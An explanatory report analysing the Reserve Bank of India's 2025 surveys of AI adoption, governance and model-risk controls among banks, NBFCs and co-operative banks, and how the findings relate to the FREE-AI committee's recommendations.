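# The Reserve Bank of India's 2025 surveys of AI use and risk controls in banks and other financial institutions

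## How the RBI surveyed AI use in 2025

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) is the country's central bank and regulates its banks and many other lenders. In the first half of 2025, it ran two surveys of how the financial institutions it oversees use artificial intelligence (AI) and control its risks. The larger survey covered 612 institutions, 127 of which (20.8%) reported using or developing AI. The smaller survey covered 76 institutions in more depth.

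The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), published on 13 August 2025, presents the survey results in about eight pages. According to Informist Media, the Indian government's Economic Survey for 2025–26 repeated the headline figure as "about 21%" of surveyed institutions. The figure is easy to misread without knowing which institutions the RBI surveyed and what it counted as AI.

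### The regulator and its committee

The RBI writes rules for 11 types of institution, which it lists in *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2026), a chapter of its annual report. Commercial banks are the best known. Urban co-operative banks (UCBs) are usually small and belong to their members. Non-banking financial companies (NBFCs) lend or invest without a banking licence, asset reconstruction companies buy bad loans and try to recover the money, and the all-India financial institutions are a handful of national development lenders. The RBI calls each of these institutions a "regulated entity", whether it is a national bank with thousands of branches or a co-operative bank with only one.

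On 6 December 2024 the RBI announced that it would set up a committee to draft a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI). It appointed the eight members on 26 December in a press release, *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement (FREE) of Artificial Intelligence(AI)* (2024). Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired the committee. The other members came from a second Indian Institute of Technology, the government, a law firm, Microsoft, HDFC Bank and the RBI. HDFC Bank was the only lender with an employee on the committee, and no member worked for an NBFC or a co-operative bank.

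The committee had five tasks and had to report within six months of its first meeting. The first task was to assess "the current level of adoption of AI in financial services" in India and abroad. The others were to review how other countries regulate AI in finance, identify the risks, recommend a framework, and consider anything else relevant. The surveys were therefore groundwork for drafting policy. The committee also met with banks, consultants and RBI departments, reviewed foreign practice, and examined the RBI's existing rules.

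The RBI, not the committee, designed the surveys, and two RBI departments carried them out. However, the FinTech Department, which ran the smaller survey, was also the committee's secretariat, and one of the department's chief general managers, Suvendu Pati, was the committee's member secretary.

The RBI had another, limited source of information on AI use. In May 2024 it had launched the EmTech Repository, which its *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2025) describes as an online register of the emerging technologies, including AI, that regulated entities adopt. By the end of March 2026, only 33 regulated entities were on the register, too few to show how far AI had spread across such a large sector.

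### The two surveys

The committee's report sets out the designs in a single paragraph, and the main facts fit in a table.

| | Supervision survey | FinTech survey |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Department of Supervision | FinTech Department |
| Dates | February to May 2025 | January to May 2025 |
| Institutions | 612 | 76 |
| Types | Various types of banks, NBFCs, asset reconstruction companies, all-India financial institutions | Selected banks and NBFCs, plus selected financial technology firms and technology companies |
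| Share of assets | Close to 90% | Over 90% |
| Subjects | AI use, technical infrastructure, governance | Risks and obstacles, governance, expectations of regulators |
| Follow-up | None described | Talks with technology chiefs at 55 of the 76 |

The committee calls the supervision survey "brief and objective". In Indian usage, an objective question normally has fixed answers to choose from, so the survey was probably a short tick-box form. Such a form works well for counting answers, but less well for finding out why a bank has no AI or what a bank means when it reports having some.

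The FinTech survey and its follow-up talks were meant to supply the reasons. After analysing the written answers, RBI staff spoke to the chief technology officers or chief digital officers of 55 of the 76 institutions (72%, calculated from the published numbers). Many of the report's explanations, such as why institutions preferred simple models to advanced ones, come from these conversations. These explanations are useful, but they are the RBI's summary of what executives said, and the committee does not say how many executives held each view.

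The smaller survey covered fewer than 76 banks and NBFCs that hold over 90% of "the asset size", while the larger one covered 612 institutions that hold close to 90%. These percentages probably refer to different totals, because otherwise the larger survey must have missed a big institution that the smaller one reached. One total may cover only banks and NBFCs, and the other everything the Department of Supervision oversees, but the committee does not define either.

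The report also leaves out how the departments chose the institutions and how many they approached that never replied. It identifies 171 of the 612 institutions as NBFCs but gives no number for any other type. Regional rural banks fall outside the Department of Supervision's remit, and rural co-operative banks are missing from the Reserve Bank of India's list of institutions the department supervises. Both groups were therefore probably absent from the survey, although both are regulated entities. The committee's chapter on method mentions scheduled commercial banks, NBFCs, all-India financial institutions and financial technology firms, but not the UCBs and asset reconstruction companies for which the committee later reports results.

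Adding the 76 institutions in one survey to the 612 in the other would almost certainly count the biggest banks twice, since each survey covers around nine-tenths of assets.

### What counted as adoption

A footnote defines an AI adopter, for the survey's purposes, as an institution that "has either deployed or is developing any AI systems" for at least one use. By this definition, 127 institutions were adopters.

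This is a low threshold, and a bank with one chatbot still in development counts the same as a bank with hundreds of models at work in lending, fraud detection and marketing. The text does not divide the 127 institutions into those with a working system and those still building their first, so the number actually using AI could be anything up to 127.

The meaning of "AI" was also loose. According to the committee, most respondents relied largely on "simple rule based non learning" models and on moderately complex machine learning. A rule-based system applies conditions written by people, such as holding any card payment above a certain sum if it comes from a country where the customer has never spent before. It doesn't learn from data, and banks used such systems long before AI regulation became a concern. The committee's glossary uses a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation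 and Development, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It is debatable whether a fixed rule infers anything, so two banks with the same fraud filter could have given opposite answers in good faith about whether they used AI.

Both features raise the count of adopters. If the survey had covered only learning systems in live use, the count would have been lower than 127, perhaps far lower.

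The survey may also have understated AI use, though by how much is unknown. Many lenders outsource whole services to firms that may use AI to deliver them. The committee observes that outsourcing agreements do not currently cover AI-specific governance and risk explicitly. A small lender might not know that its contractor's software contains AI, or might not regard it as something the lender itself had "deployed". Similarly, it might not know that employees use public chatbots at work on their own initiative, or might not count that use as its own.

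### A share of institutions is not a share of banking

The 20.8% is a share of institutions, so a large institution counts the same as a small one. If 20 of a country's 100 lenders use AI and those 20 hold 85% of all lenders' assets, adoption is 20% by number of institutions and 85% by assets. The first figure measures how many managements have AI to oversee, while the second measures how much of the country's banking takes place in institutions that use any AI, though not how much of that banking involves AI.

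The committee gives no asset-weighted adoption rate for India. The rate would almost certainly be well above 20.8%, since adoption was concentrated among the larger institutions, but it can't be calculated from the published material. The "close to 90%" in the description of the supervision survey is the share of assets held by all 612 institutions, including the 485 (derived) that had no AI, so it can't be used as the adoption rate.

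The share of all RBI-regulated institutions that have AI is probably lower than the survey's 20.8%. The institutions outside the survey hold only about a tenth of assets, so most of them are presumably small, and small institutions were the least likely to have AI.

Surveys of big banks alone give a very different impression. *Cloud, AI-ML top emerging techs adopted by Indian banks, reveals RBI survey* (Panda, 2024) reported on a November 2024 RBI survey of 12 state-owned and 19 private banks, in which AI with machine learning and cloud computing were the two most widely adopted emerging technologies. Business Standard's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026) covered a poll of 40 executives at 18 major banks and NBFCs, in which seven in ten chief data officers reported using AI "actively". That sample was small, and the pollster, Zeta, sells banking technology. Some of the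 difference from the RBI's 2025 results must come from surveying only large institutions, and some is surely due to timing, because the RBI's figures describe early 2025 and AI has changed a great deal since.

### How far to trust the answers

The surveys rely on what institutions told their own regulator. The committee does not describe checking the answers against inspections or system records, and the follow-up talks were not audits. It is also unclear who filled in the forms, which matters because a compliance officer, for example, may not know what AI tools the marketing team has bought.

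Institutions could have had reasons to overstate or understate their use of AI. The RBI had just set up a committee with "enablement" in its name, so a bank might have wanted to look modern. It might also have preferred not to mention a half-finished system while nobody knew what rules would follow. Small institutions have particular reason to be cautious, since the RBI imposed 172 of its 241 penalties in the year to March 2026, for breaches of all kinds, on co-operative banks. On questions about controls, over-reporting seems more likely than under-reporting, because any respondent can see that "yes" is the better answer to whether it keeps audit logs. The low percentages for controls may therefore still be too high.

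Several percentages also have no stated base. For example, the committee writes that one-third of "the respondents" had some board-level framework for overseeing AI. That could mean 204 of the 612 surveyed institutions, about 42 of the 127 adopters, or about 25 of the 76 in the FinTech survey (all derived). The base is also unclear for the 35% of respondents that used the public cloud. Other results appear only in charts. For instance, the text lists the main barriers to adoption, such as a shortage of skilled staff and high costs, but not their percentages.

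The RBI does not appear to have published the questionnaires, which would resolve much of this uncertainty, or the data. The report's six annexures cover the committee's meetings, its secretariat's meetings, the government's IndiaAI programme, possible changes to RBI rules, an outline for a board policy on AI and a sample form for reporting AI incidents. In its 2026 annual report chapter, the RBI mentions a study of "adoption of AI in supervised entities" but gives no results and does not say whether this was the 612-institution survey. It also mentions later questionnaires to all major banks that covered AI applications, among other topics, so it probably has a good deal more information than it has released.

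The committee writes that "85% of the respondents (68)" to the FinTech survey saw a need for a regulatory framework, but it does not give the base for that percentage. The figures do not match the survey's 76 respondents. By this report's calculations, 68 of 76 is 89%, and no whole number of institutions out of 76 rounds to 85%, because 64 gives 84% and 65 gives 86%. The survey's result on generative AI does fit a base of 76, since 51 of 76 is 67%, the figure the committee reports.

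The 68 may be the number of institutions that answered this question, in which case about 58 of them (85%) supported a framework. It may instead be the number in favour, but 68 is 85% of 80, and the report gives no base of 80. The discrepancy could also be a simple mistake. The broad finding is much the same either way. Support among all 76 institutions was 76% if 58 were in favour and 89% if 68 were.

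## Which institutions used AI, and for what

The 127 adopters were mostly larger institutions, and most of their AI was simple. The smallest co-operative banks reported using none. AI was more common among the big commercial banks, but even their AI consisted largely of rule-based systems and early trials of more advanced models.

### Adoption by type of institution

No Tier 1 urban co-operative bank (UCB) in the survey reported using AI, and adoption was below 10% in Tiers 2 and 3. The report's text gives no figure for Tier 4. The RBI sorts UCBs into these tiers mainly by deposits. Tier 1 covers deposits of up to ₹100 crore (₹1 billion, or roughly $12 million), Tier 2 up to ₹1,000 crore and Tier 3 up to ₹10,000 crore, while Tier 4 covers the few UCBs with larger deposits. Tier 1 also includes every UCB with only one branch and every UCB for salary earners, whatever their deposits.

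Of the 171 NBFCs, 27% were using AI "in some manner". That works out to about 46 companies, which leaves about 81 adopters among the other 441 institutions.

Those 441 can be divided further using a trade press article, *RBI Panel flags AI gap in Co-op Banks, moots shared ‘Landing Zones’* (Jha, 2025), which reported that the RBI surveyed 264 UCBs and that 16 of them had AI. Jha probably took these numbers from a chart in the committee's report. The numbers given here come from this one article, but 16 out of 264 is 6%, which fits the committee's "below 10%".

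| Type of institution | Surveyed | Adopters | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBs | 264 (Jha) | 16 (Jha) | 6% (derived) |
| NBFCs | 171 | About 46 (derived) | 27% |
| All others, including commercial banks, all-India financial institutions and asset reconstruction companies | 177 (derived) | About 65 (derived) | 37% (derived) |
| Total | 612 | 127 | 20.8% |

The "all others" row includes asset reconstruction companies, none of which had any AI, so the rate among the rest of that group must have been above 37%. The committee writes that adoption was greater at the larger state-owned and private banks, but doesn't give a figure in its text.

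The committee attributes the low overall figure to smaller UCBs and NBFCs. If Jha's numbers are right, the UCBs mattered far more. NBFCs were above the survey's average, while UCBs made up 248 of the 485 institutions without AI (derived). Leaving out the UCBs raises the adoption rate to 32%, or 111 of 348. If the RBI had surveyed twice as many UCBs and found the same share of adopters among them, the overall rate would have been about 16%. The 20.8% figure therefore depends heavily on how many UCBs the RBI included, and a later survey with a different mix could show adoption rising or falling even if no institution had changed its use of AI.

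The committee attributes smaller institutions' lower use of AI to capacity constraints, infrastructure costs and a limited business case. The business case is weaker for them because a fraud model for 20,000 customers may prevent only a thousandth of the losses that one for 20 million would, but it costs much more than a thousandth as much.

An earlier RBI study, *How Indian Banks are Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, also linked the pace of adoption to a bank's size, measured by total assets, according to Businessworld. The study linked it to the capital adequacy ratio too, which compares a bank's own capital with the risks on its books. Private banks were ahead, and the study attributed their interest in AI to customers who were often wealthier and more financially aware. A small bank with poorer customers may therefore have had less reason to want AI and less money to pay for it.

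### Mostly simple models

Apart from rule-based systems, most respondents relied on machine learning that the committee calls "moderately complex", and few used advanced models. The committee does not define "moderately complex", but the term probably covers established techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. Logistic regression can estimate a borrower's probability of default from a weighted sum of facts like income and past repayments, while decision trees sort cases through a series of questions.

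In the follow-up talks, executives said they preferred simpler models because these were easier to implement, worked with old computer systems, and were easier to control and explain. For example, a lender with a fixed rule against lending to anyone who missed a payment in the past six months can tell a rejected applicant exactly why, and can change the rule quickly. A neural network that weighs hundreds of inputs may predict defaults better, but the lender would struggle to give the applicant a reason.

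Institutions wanted AI mainly to make processes more efficient, deal better with customers and help staff make decisions. In most cases, they had used it only for predictive analysis, finding potential customers and answering routine queries with chatbots.

The committee also reports a preference for running AI in the cloud because it cost less and was easy to expand. However, only 35% of respondents used the public cloud, in which a provider rents computers to many customers. If most institutions did prefer the cloud, many must have used private or mixed arrangements, or not yet acted on the preference.

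### The 583 applications

The institutions reported 583 AI applications in production or under development. The committee doesn't say which survey this total comes from, but it was probably the supervision survey, whose definition of adoption also included systems under development. If so, adopters averaged 4.6 applications each (derived).

The number of applications per adopter probably varied widely around this average. If ten big banks had 30 applications each, for example, the other 117 adopters would have averaged 2.4.

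The committee gives percentages for four categories, and footnotes in the RBI's report list examples for three of them. The counts below are calculated from these percentages.

| Category | Share | Approximate count | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 15.6% | 91 | No footnote; elsewhere the committee mentions chatbots for customer queries |
| Credit underwriting | 13.7% | 80 | Credit scoring for personal loans and credit cards; software that extracts data from loan documents |
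| Sales and marketing | 11.8% | 69 | Predicting which customers will leave, buy another product or be most valuable over time; ranking potential customers; generating banners |
| Cybersecurity | 10.6% | 62 | Threat intelligence platforms, security monitoring and detection of network attacks |

Credit underwriting means deciding whether to lend to someone and on what terms. The 80 models in the second row fall under a category that covers both systems that score a borrower's chance of repaying and software that copies figures from a payslip into a loan application. Copying mistakes can also harm a borrower. The committee's text doesn't give the number of credit-scoring models among the 80, which is probably the most important number missing from this part of the survey.

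The committee says the four categories are popular partly because they have structured workflows, are easier to implement and carry "lower risks". The last reason fits document reading better than credit scoring.

Most of the cybersecurity applications were products from outside companies, such as Darktrace and Trend Micro. A lender could therefore count as an adopter by buying a security product, without building a model or employing anyone who could. Because the RBI required only one use of any kind, Telecomlive's *AI adoption in Indian financial services still nascent*, which summarises the government's Economic Survey, is misleading when it describes the 21% as institutions that are implementing or building AI "for their core operations".

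The four categories account for about 302 applications, or 52% of the total. The text gives no shares for the other 281 or so, which probably include fraud detection unless respondents counted it as cybersecurity. Some of the applications still under development were for institutions' own staff, including coding assistants and tools for internal administration.

### Generative AI

In the FinTech survey, 67% of the 76 institutions were exploring at least one use for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

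That figure can't be compared with the 20.8%, because the institutions in this smaller survey were more likely than small co-operative banks to try something new. "Exploring" is also a weaker test than "developing". A bank whose managers had watched a few vendor demonstrations could reasonably say it was exploring generative AI, but the supervision survey would not have counted it as an adopter.

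The talks with technology chiefs showed that most of this exploration was experimental and narrow. Typical projects were basic customer support and internal chatbots to help employees work faster. Institutions were reluctant to use generative AI in customer-facing financial services because they worried about sensitive data, bias and the difficulty of explaining the models' outputs.

Institutions accepted some uses that involved customers, since their experiments included basic customer support. They seem to have been comfortable with a chatbot that gives a branch's opening hours, but not with one that recommends an investment or discusses why the bank refused a loan. Generative models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, and a customer may act on bad financial advice before anyone at the bank notices.

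Executives also suggested using AI to reach people who have little or no access to banking, through chatbots in several languages, automated identity checks, and support for agents who provide banking services outside branches. They also suggested alternative credit scoring, which uses information other than past loans and so could help lenders assess people who have never borrowed. The committee gives utility payments, mobile phone use and tax filings as examples of such information elsewhere in its report.

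These were mostly hopes. The executives said data on such customers was sparse, many people lacked financial knowledge, and the costs and returns were a problem. Lenders thus know least about the people who might gain most from alternative scoring, and a model trained on little data may score them inaccurately.

### What held institutions back

Respondents said the main barriers were a shortage of skilled staff, high costs, a lack of good data for training models, too little computing power, and legal uncertainty.

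A few institutions were trying to deal with the skills shortage by running training programmes, working with universities such as the Indian Institutes of Technology, holding hackathons or setting up specialist AI centres. Many others said they had to rely on self-learning because the industry had no comprehensive training of its own.

Many institutions with plenty of data said it was hard to get structured, high-quality data out of their older systems. Smaller lenders also had fewer customers and shorter records for AI to learn from. Respondents pointed out that AI is not "plug-and-play", because an institution needs skilled people to adapt it to its own business. Smaller institutions asked for low-cost, secure places to experiment before they put a system into use.

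The committee attributes the gap between large and small institutions partly to the limited business case for AI, so some institutions may have had little use for it, rather than wanting it and being unable to get it. Cheaper computing would help a co-operative bank that has a useful project but can't afford the hardware, but it would do much less for a single-branch bank whose manager knows most of the borrowers and sees no need for a scoring model. The committee doesn't estimate how many institutions were in each position.

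Apart from large banks and NBFCs, most institutions concentrated on uses that would bring quick financial returns, because they feared that rapid changes in hardware and models would soon make anything they bought obsolete. Later evidence suggests that this caution was reasonable. Business Standard's *Fintech AI adoption* (2026) covered a PwC India survey in which 84% of fintech respondents had yet to see measurable financial results from AI, despite heavy investment. A small co-operative bank, with less money and fewer engineers than a typical fintech company, had little reason to expect better results.

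### The risks they saw

Institutions identified data privacy, cybersecurity, governance and loss of reputation as the main risks. In the follow-up talks, they were also wary of advanced AI because it was opaque and unpredictable, and therefore difficult to govern.

The four main risks do not include unfair treatment of customers, although bias came up in the discussions of generative AI. This may reflect the question more than the institutions' priorities. The committee labels its chart of the answers "institutional risk", so respondents may have thought mainly about risks to their own organisation. A biased lending model can damage a bank's reputation, but it harms the rejected borrower first, perhaps without either of them finding out.

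Financial institutions ranked AI-enabled threats as their biggest cyber risk for the next 12 months, Outlook Money reported, in a survey published in the RBI's June 2026 Financial Stability Report. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Cyber Attacks Identified as Major Threat to Indian Banking System* (2026), the survey covered 43 institutions, and 98% of them rated their current cyber risk as low to moderate. Those ratings may have been optimistic, because many institutions were still in the early stages of preparing for AI-specific threats.

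Risk from outside suppliers ranked second in the 2026 survey. Outlook Money noted that banks depended heavily on vendors for cybersecurity, which fits the 2025 finding that most AI security applications were third-party products. Buying AI for security may therefore reduce one of a bank's two biggest cyber risks but increase the other, its supplier risk. The 2026 survey measured which risks institutions feared, so it can't show whether more of them had adopted AI.

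### Adoption evidence from 2026

The most detailed later evidence on use comes from Zeta's poll of 40 executives at 18 major banks and NBFCs. Seven in ten chief data officers reported using AI "actively", and Business Standard put the share that had reached "scaled deployment" at 30%.

Neither number can be compared with the RBI's, partly because Zeta polled large institutions. "Actively" is also a different test from having at least one system in use or development. The sample was probably very small too, since the 70% refers only to chief data officers. If each institution had one such officer, at most 18 people answered, and the 70% represents at most about 13 of them.

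The poll found that banks were still keeping AI to low-stakes tasks that people could review, such as customer support, fraud detection, document handling and checking software quality. They used it much less for whole workflows and for decisions with serious consequences. Large banks had described similar caution to the RBI more than a year earlier, so by 2026 they may have been using more AI, but for similar work.

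Less information is available about NBFCs. Business Standard's *NBFCs' dependence on bank borrowings rose in 2025* (2026) summarised an article by RBI staff in the central bank's October 2026 Bulletin that discussed their use of AI. According to the summary, AI was still "emerging" in NBFCs' lending, risk management and operations. NBFCs were also forming partnerships with fintech firms, which may make their use of AI harder to count. The summary gives no new adoption rate to compare with the 27% from early 2025.

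## Board oversight and control of AI models

One-third of respondents had some kind of board-level framework for overseeing AI, and most of these were large state-owned and private banks. One-quarter had formal processes for handling AI incidents or failures. The Reserve Bank of India's committee does not say what total either fraction is based on.

The one-third were mostly large banks, and India has only a dozen state-owned banks and about 20 private ones, not counting small finance banks. That is too few to make up most of one-third of all 612 institutions, so the figure is more likely to be a share of the 127 adopters or of the 76 institutions in the FinTech survey.

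If the base was the 127 institutions using or building AI, about 85 of them had no board framework for it. Large banks would account for more than half of the 42 or so frameworks (derived), leaving at most 20 for the other 95 or so adopters. Outside the biggest banks, about one adopter in five or fewer would then have had board oversight of AI.

### Boards, incidents and staff training

The committee counted "some level" of board framework, which is a loose test. A board that receives a quarterly list of every AI system and its problems could have answered yes, but so could one that once approved a technology policy with a paragraph on AI.

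The committee argues that without a formal policy, teams in the same institution may have different ideas of acceptable risk, and the directors may not find out. For example, a credit department might refuse to let customer data leave the bank's servers while the marketing department pastes the same data into a public chatbot.

The committee also distinguishes ordinary system failures, such as server outages, from failures in which a model keeps running but its outputs become unreliable. A bank's normal incident process starts when something stops working. An unreliable model may not set off an alarm, so a bank with sound procedures for outages may have none for unreliable outputs. A formal process for AI failures would settle in advance who can switch a model off, what replaces it, and who contacts the customers already affected.

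Some institutions said they had added AI risks to their existing product approval and risk management processes. They had not set up separate AI risk teams because they were still at an early stage. That is sensible for a lender with one chatbot, which would cost less than a dedicated team. However, product approval usually takes place before launch, and many AI failures develop later. A lender may also skip approval for a new scoring model in an existing loan product because it doesn't consider the model a new product.

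Most respondents did not mention training employees about AI risks. Some may have done so without mentioning it, especially if the question was open-ended. The few training programmes that institutions described mainly taught AI skills, which are different from knowing when to distrust a model. A loan officer should know that a credit model's scores are less reliable for kinds of borrower that were rare in its training data, but doesn't need to be able to build the model.

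### Training data

Most institutions had no dedicated policy for training AI models. They used their general technology, cybersecurity and privacy policies to govern data sourcing, preparation, storage, protection and bias detection, an approach the committee calls "fragmented".

General policies cover part of the problem. A privacy policy may set out who can open a customer's file and how long the bank keeps it, but it probably won't cover whether the files make good training data. A lender could comply with every privacy rule and still train a credit model only on people to whom it has already lent. It would have no repayment records for the applicants it rejected, so the model's predictions for similar people may be poor.

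Most institutions also had no system for tracing data from its source to the model. Tracing matters most when someone challenges a decision. Suppose a lender turns down a woman because her record shows a default, and she says she has never missed a payment. The lender has to find out whether the entry came from a credit bureau, from another customer with the same name, or from a mistake in moving records out of an old computer system. If it can trace the entry, it can correct her record, find other customers with the same error, and check whether the faulty records were used to train the model. Otherwise, it may correct her record without finding the other customers affected.

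The RBI's draft rules of July 2026 would have institutions appoint data owners, stewards and custodians, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026).

### Controls on the models

Each control in the survey was in place at fewer than two-fifths of respondents. The percentages below come from the Reserve Bank of India, and the counts are derived.

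| Control | Share | Count out of 127 | What it does | What a lender may miss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | 37% | 47* | Refits the model to newer data | The model still reflects old conditions |
| Bias and fairness validation | 35% | 44 | Compares results across groups of customers | The model works well on average but badly for one group |
| Human-in-the-loop | 28% | 36 | Involves people in the model's work, for example by having them review its decisions | An unusual case that the model handles badly |
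| Drift monitoring | 21% | 27* | Compares current data and results with those from training | Accuracy is slowly falling |
| Audit logs | 18% | 23 | Record inputs, outputs and model versions | How the model reached a past decision |
| Interpretation tools | 15% | 19 | Estimate how much each input affected a prediction | The model relies on something irrelevant or unfair |
| Regular audits | 14% | 18 | Check the model and its other controls | A control exists only on paper |
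| Real-time performance monitoring | 14% | 18* | Tracks the model's results as they arrive | A sudden failure, such as a broken data feed |
| Bias mitigation protocols | 10% | 13 | Set out how to correct a bias | Staff find a bias but nobody fixes it |

\* The committee gives these three percentages for "respondents". They directly follow figures for the 127 adopters, so the base is probably the same.

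The human-in-the-loop figure may include some weak arrangements. The committee's glossary defines the term as involving human expertise in an AI system's life cycle, particularly in training and deployment. That could cover both a credit officer who reviews every rejection and an analyst who labelled some training data two years ago. Even the credit officer may be a weak safeguard if he has to approve 200 cases a day and the model is usually right, because people in that position tend to stop checking.

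The committee names two interpretation tools, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Both can explain a single prediction.

SHAP divides the prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a model that uses only missed payments and loan size gives the average applicant an 8% chance of default and one applicant 20%. Her missed payments alone raise the estimate from 8% to 14%, while her loan size alone raises it to 10%. Missed payments therefore add 6 percentage points if SHAP counts them first and 10 if it counts them second, and SHAP uses the average, 8. Loan size adds 2 or 6 points, for an average of 4. The two contributions add up to the 12-point difference between her estimate and the average applicant's.

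LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, with a little more income in one and one fewer missed payment in another, and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real applicant. The formula shows which inputs mattered for people like her, even if the full model is too complicated to read.

Neither tool can show whether the prediction was right. They might show that a score depends heavily on the applicant's postcode, but the lender still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

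### How a credit model goes wrong

An invented example shows how the controls differ. A lender makes 1,000 personal loans a month using a model that went live on 1 January. The model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default within a year, and at first this is accurate. On 1 July, local factories cut overtime, and the default rate among borrowers doubles to 8%. The model still predicts 4% because it uses last year's income, which doesn't reflect the lost overtime. The software runs normally, but each month's loans will now lead to about 80 defaults instead of the 40 the lender expects.

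Scheduled retraining would correct the model slowly. Every January, the lender retrains it on the latest calendar year of loans with a full 12 months of results. In the first January after the overtime cuts, these are loans from the year before the model went live, and most of their first 12 months had passed before the cuts in July. If defaults occur evenly through the year, the new version predicts a default rate of only about 4.5%. The prediction doesn't reach 7.5% until the following January, 18 months after the cuts.

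Drift monitoring could detect a change in loan applicants within weeks. If 10% of applicants in the training data had taken out another loan in the previous three months, and that share jumped to 22% in July, a monthly check on incoming data would detect the change in early August. The check would not prove that defaults would rise, and it would find nothing if the new applicants' data looked the same as the old applicants' data.

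The lender can also check results. If 30 borrowers normally fall 30 days behind each month and 60 do so in August, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Staff would know by early September that something was wrong, when the lender had made 2,000 loans using outdated scores, compared with 18,000 by the second retraining.

**An audit log** would help staff once they knew about the problem, though it would not alert them to it. In September, they could use it to find which of the 2,000 new borrowers the model had narrowly approved, and offer them help before they fell behind. If an applicant the lender rejected in August complained the following February, the log would show the data, model version and score behind the decision. Without it, the lender might have to run her application through the retrained model, which could give a different answer.

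Real-time performance monitoring would add little for a credit model because defaults take months to appear. It is more useful for a fraud model that starts blocking genuine payments, since customers complain the same day.

The committee also warns that in a sudden economic downturn, credit models may assess borrowers incorrectly because they rely on patterns that no longer hold. This may lead lenders to tighten credit abruptly.

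### What the low percentages show

Some adopters had little need for particular controls, so the table does not establish that most had poor control of their AI. Many relied on rule-based systems, which need no retraining and no interpretation tools such as SHAP or LIME. Staff can also often read the weights of a small logistic regression directly. If, for example, 90 of the 127 adopters had only systems like these, the 19 that used interpretation tools would be about half of the 37 that might have needed them.

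The survey also counted institutions whose AI was still in development, which had no live performance to monitor. Others had only bought security software, which the supplier would normally retrain. The committee does not break the controls down by type of model or by risk, so an internal tool for summarising documents counts the same as a system that rejects loan applications, although the committee recommends only minimal internal audits for the first and detailed ones for the second.

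Even a fixed rule can become outdated. If a lender requires a monthly income of ₹25,000 and never reviews the figure, inflation will gradually change who qualifies. A rule can also be unfair, for instance if it excludes everyone in certain postcodes. The June 2026 draft of the RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* counts decision rules as models if they materially affect business decisions, and gives the example of a spreadsheet that sets loan prices. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* reports that the RBI issued the guidance on 3 December 2026 and that institutions remain accountable for models they buy from others.

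Audit logs are the clearest example of a control that simple systems also need. A customer refused a loan may want to know why, whether the lender used a neural network or a single rule, and someone at the lender has to be responsible for answering. When the RBI ran the surveys, its technology rules already required audit trails, and its digital lending rules required lenders to assess borrowers in an auditable way, though neither set of rules was written for AI. Some institutions may therefore have had ordinary system logs that they didn't count as AI audit logs. If so, the 18% figure understates how many could reconstruct a decision, but the committee gives no figures on this.

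Lenders also had some warning that the RBI cared about these controls. In August 2024, about six months before the supervision survey began, it had published draft principles on managing the risks of credit models. The draft was not binding and did not cover other kinds of models.

The best evidence of weak control is that 37% of institutions retrained their models but only 21% monitored drift. Drift is relevant to any institution that retrains a model, because such a model learns from data, so this comparison excludes many adopters that had no use for the control. Even if every institution that monitored drift also retrained, at least 43% of those that retrained did not monitor it (derived). This holds whether the base is 127 or 76 institutions, provided that both percentages share it.

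The gap is wider for bias. At least seven in ten of the institutions that tested for it had no protocol for correcting it (derived). Some may have fixed problems case by case. However, the committee found that the testing stopped at the development stage, and a model that treats groups fairly at launch may not continue to do so. In the invented example, the overtime cuts affected factory workers much more than civil servants. A fairness test in December would have found nothing wrong, and a lender that never repeated it would not learn that its model had become much less accurate for one group than for the other.

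## How the findings fed into the committee's recommendations

The surveys helped persuade the committee to emphasise innovation, but the committee did not link any of its 26 recommendations to a particular survey result. Some recommendations closely match what institutions reported, while others are based on different arguments. The RBI had also proposed principles for credit models before either survey began.

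### Seven principles and 26 recommendations

The Reserve Bank of India's committee started from seven principles, which it calls Sutras (Sanskrit for "threads"). They are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. "Innovation over restraint" means that responsible innovation takes priority over caution when other things are equal.

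Of the committee's 26 recommendations, the first 13 are meant to enable innovation through infrastructure, policy and training, and the last 13 are meant to contain risk.

In paragraph 1.5.2, the committee writes that consultation and survey feedback led it "to place specific emphasis on fostering AI innovation". This is its clearest statement of how the surveys affected its thinking. The low adoption found in the surveys supports that emphasis, but few adopters monitored or audited their AI systems, which is a reason for caution.

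The emphasis may also reflect who took part. The respondents were the firms that would benefit from help with innovation, and customers answered neither survey. The report's annexures list 19 parties that met the committee and 58 organisations that met its secretariat, but no consumer organisations or urban co-operative banks. The surveys therefore seem to have been the only direct way for urban co-operative banks to give the committee information.

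### Which recommendations match the findings

The committee writes that it used industry surveys, consultations and international studies to identify what AI adoption requires and what risks it brings. Its section on the 26 recommendations doesn't mention either survey, so the links below are inferred from matching subjects, and the strength given for each is this report's judgement.

| What institutions reported | Recommendation | Strength of link |
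|---|---|---|
| Smaller institutions wanted cheap, secure places to experiment | 2: AI innovation sandbox | Strong: they asked for something very similar |
| High costs and too little computing power | 3: Shared computing and funding | Strong for computing, weak for the size of the fund |
| Too few skilled staff and no comprehensive industry training | 10: Training for boards and staff | Strong for staff, weaker for boards |
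| Most had no board-level framework | 14: Board-approved AI policy | Moderate: same gap, but "framework" was undefined |
| Fragmented data policies | 15: Data governance | Strong: respondents said they needed it |
| Few monitored drift | 16: Model governance | Strong for monitoring, absent for autonomous AI |
| Few monitored performance in real time | 21: Continuity plans for AI failures | Moderate: no result on backup arrangements |
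| Few had formal incident processes | 22: Reporting AI incidents to regulators | Moderate: internal processes differ from outside reporting |
| Few kept audit logs | 23: Inventory of AI systems | Weak: a log and an inventory record different things |
| Few carried out regular audits | 24: Risk-based audits | Strong: same control |

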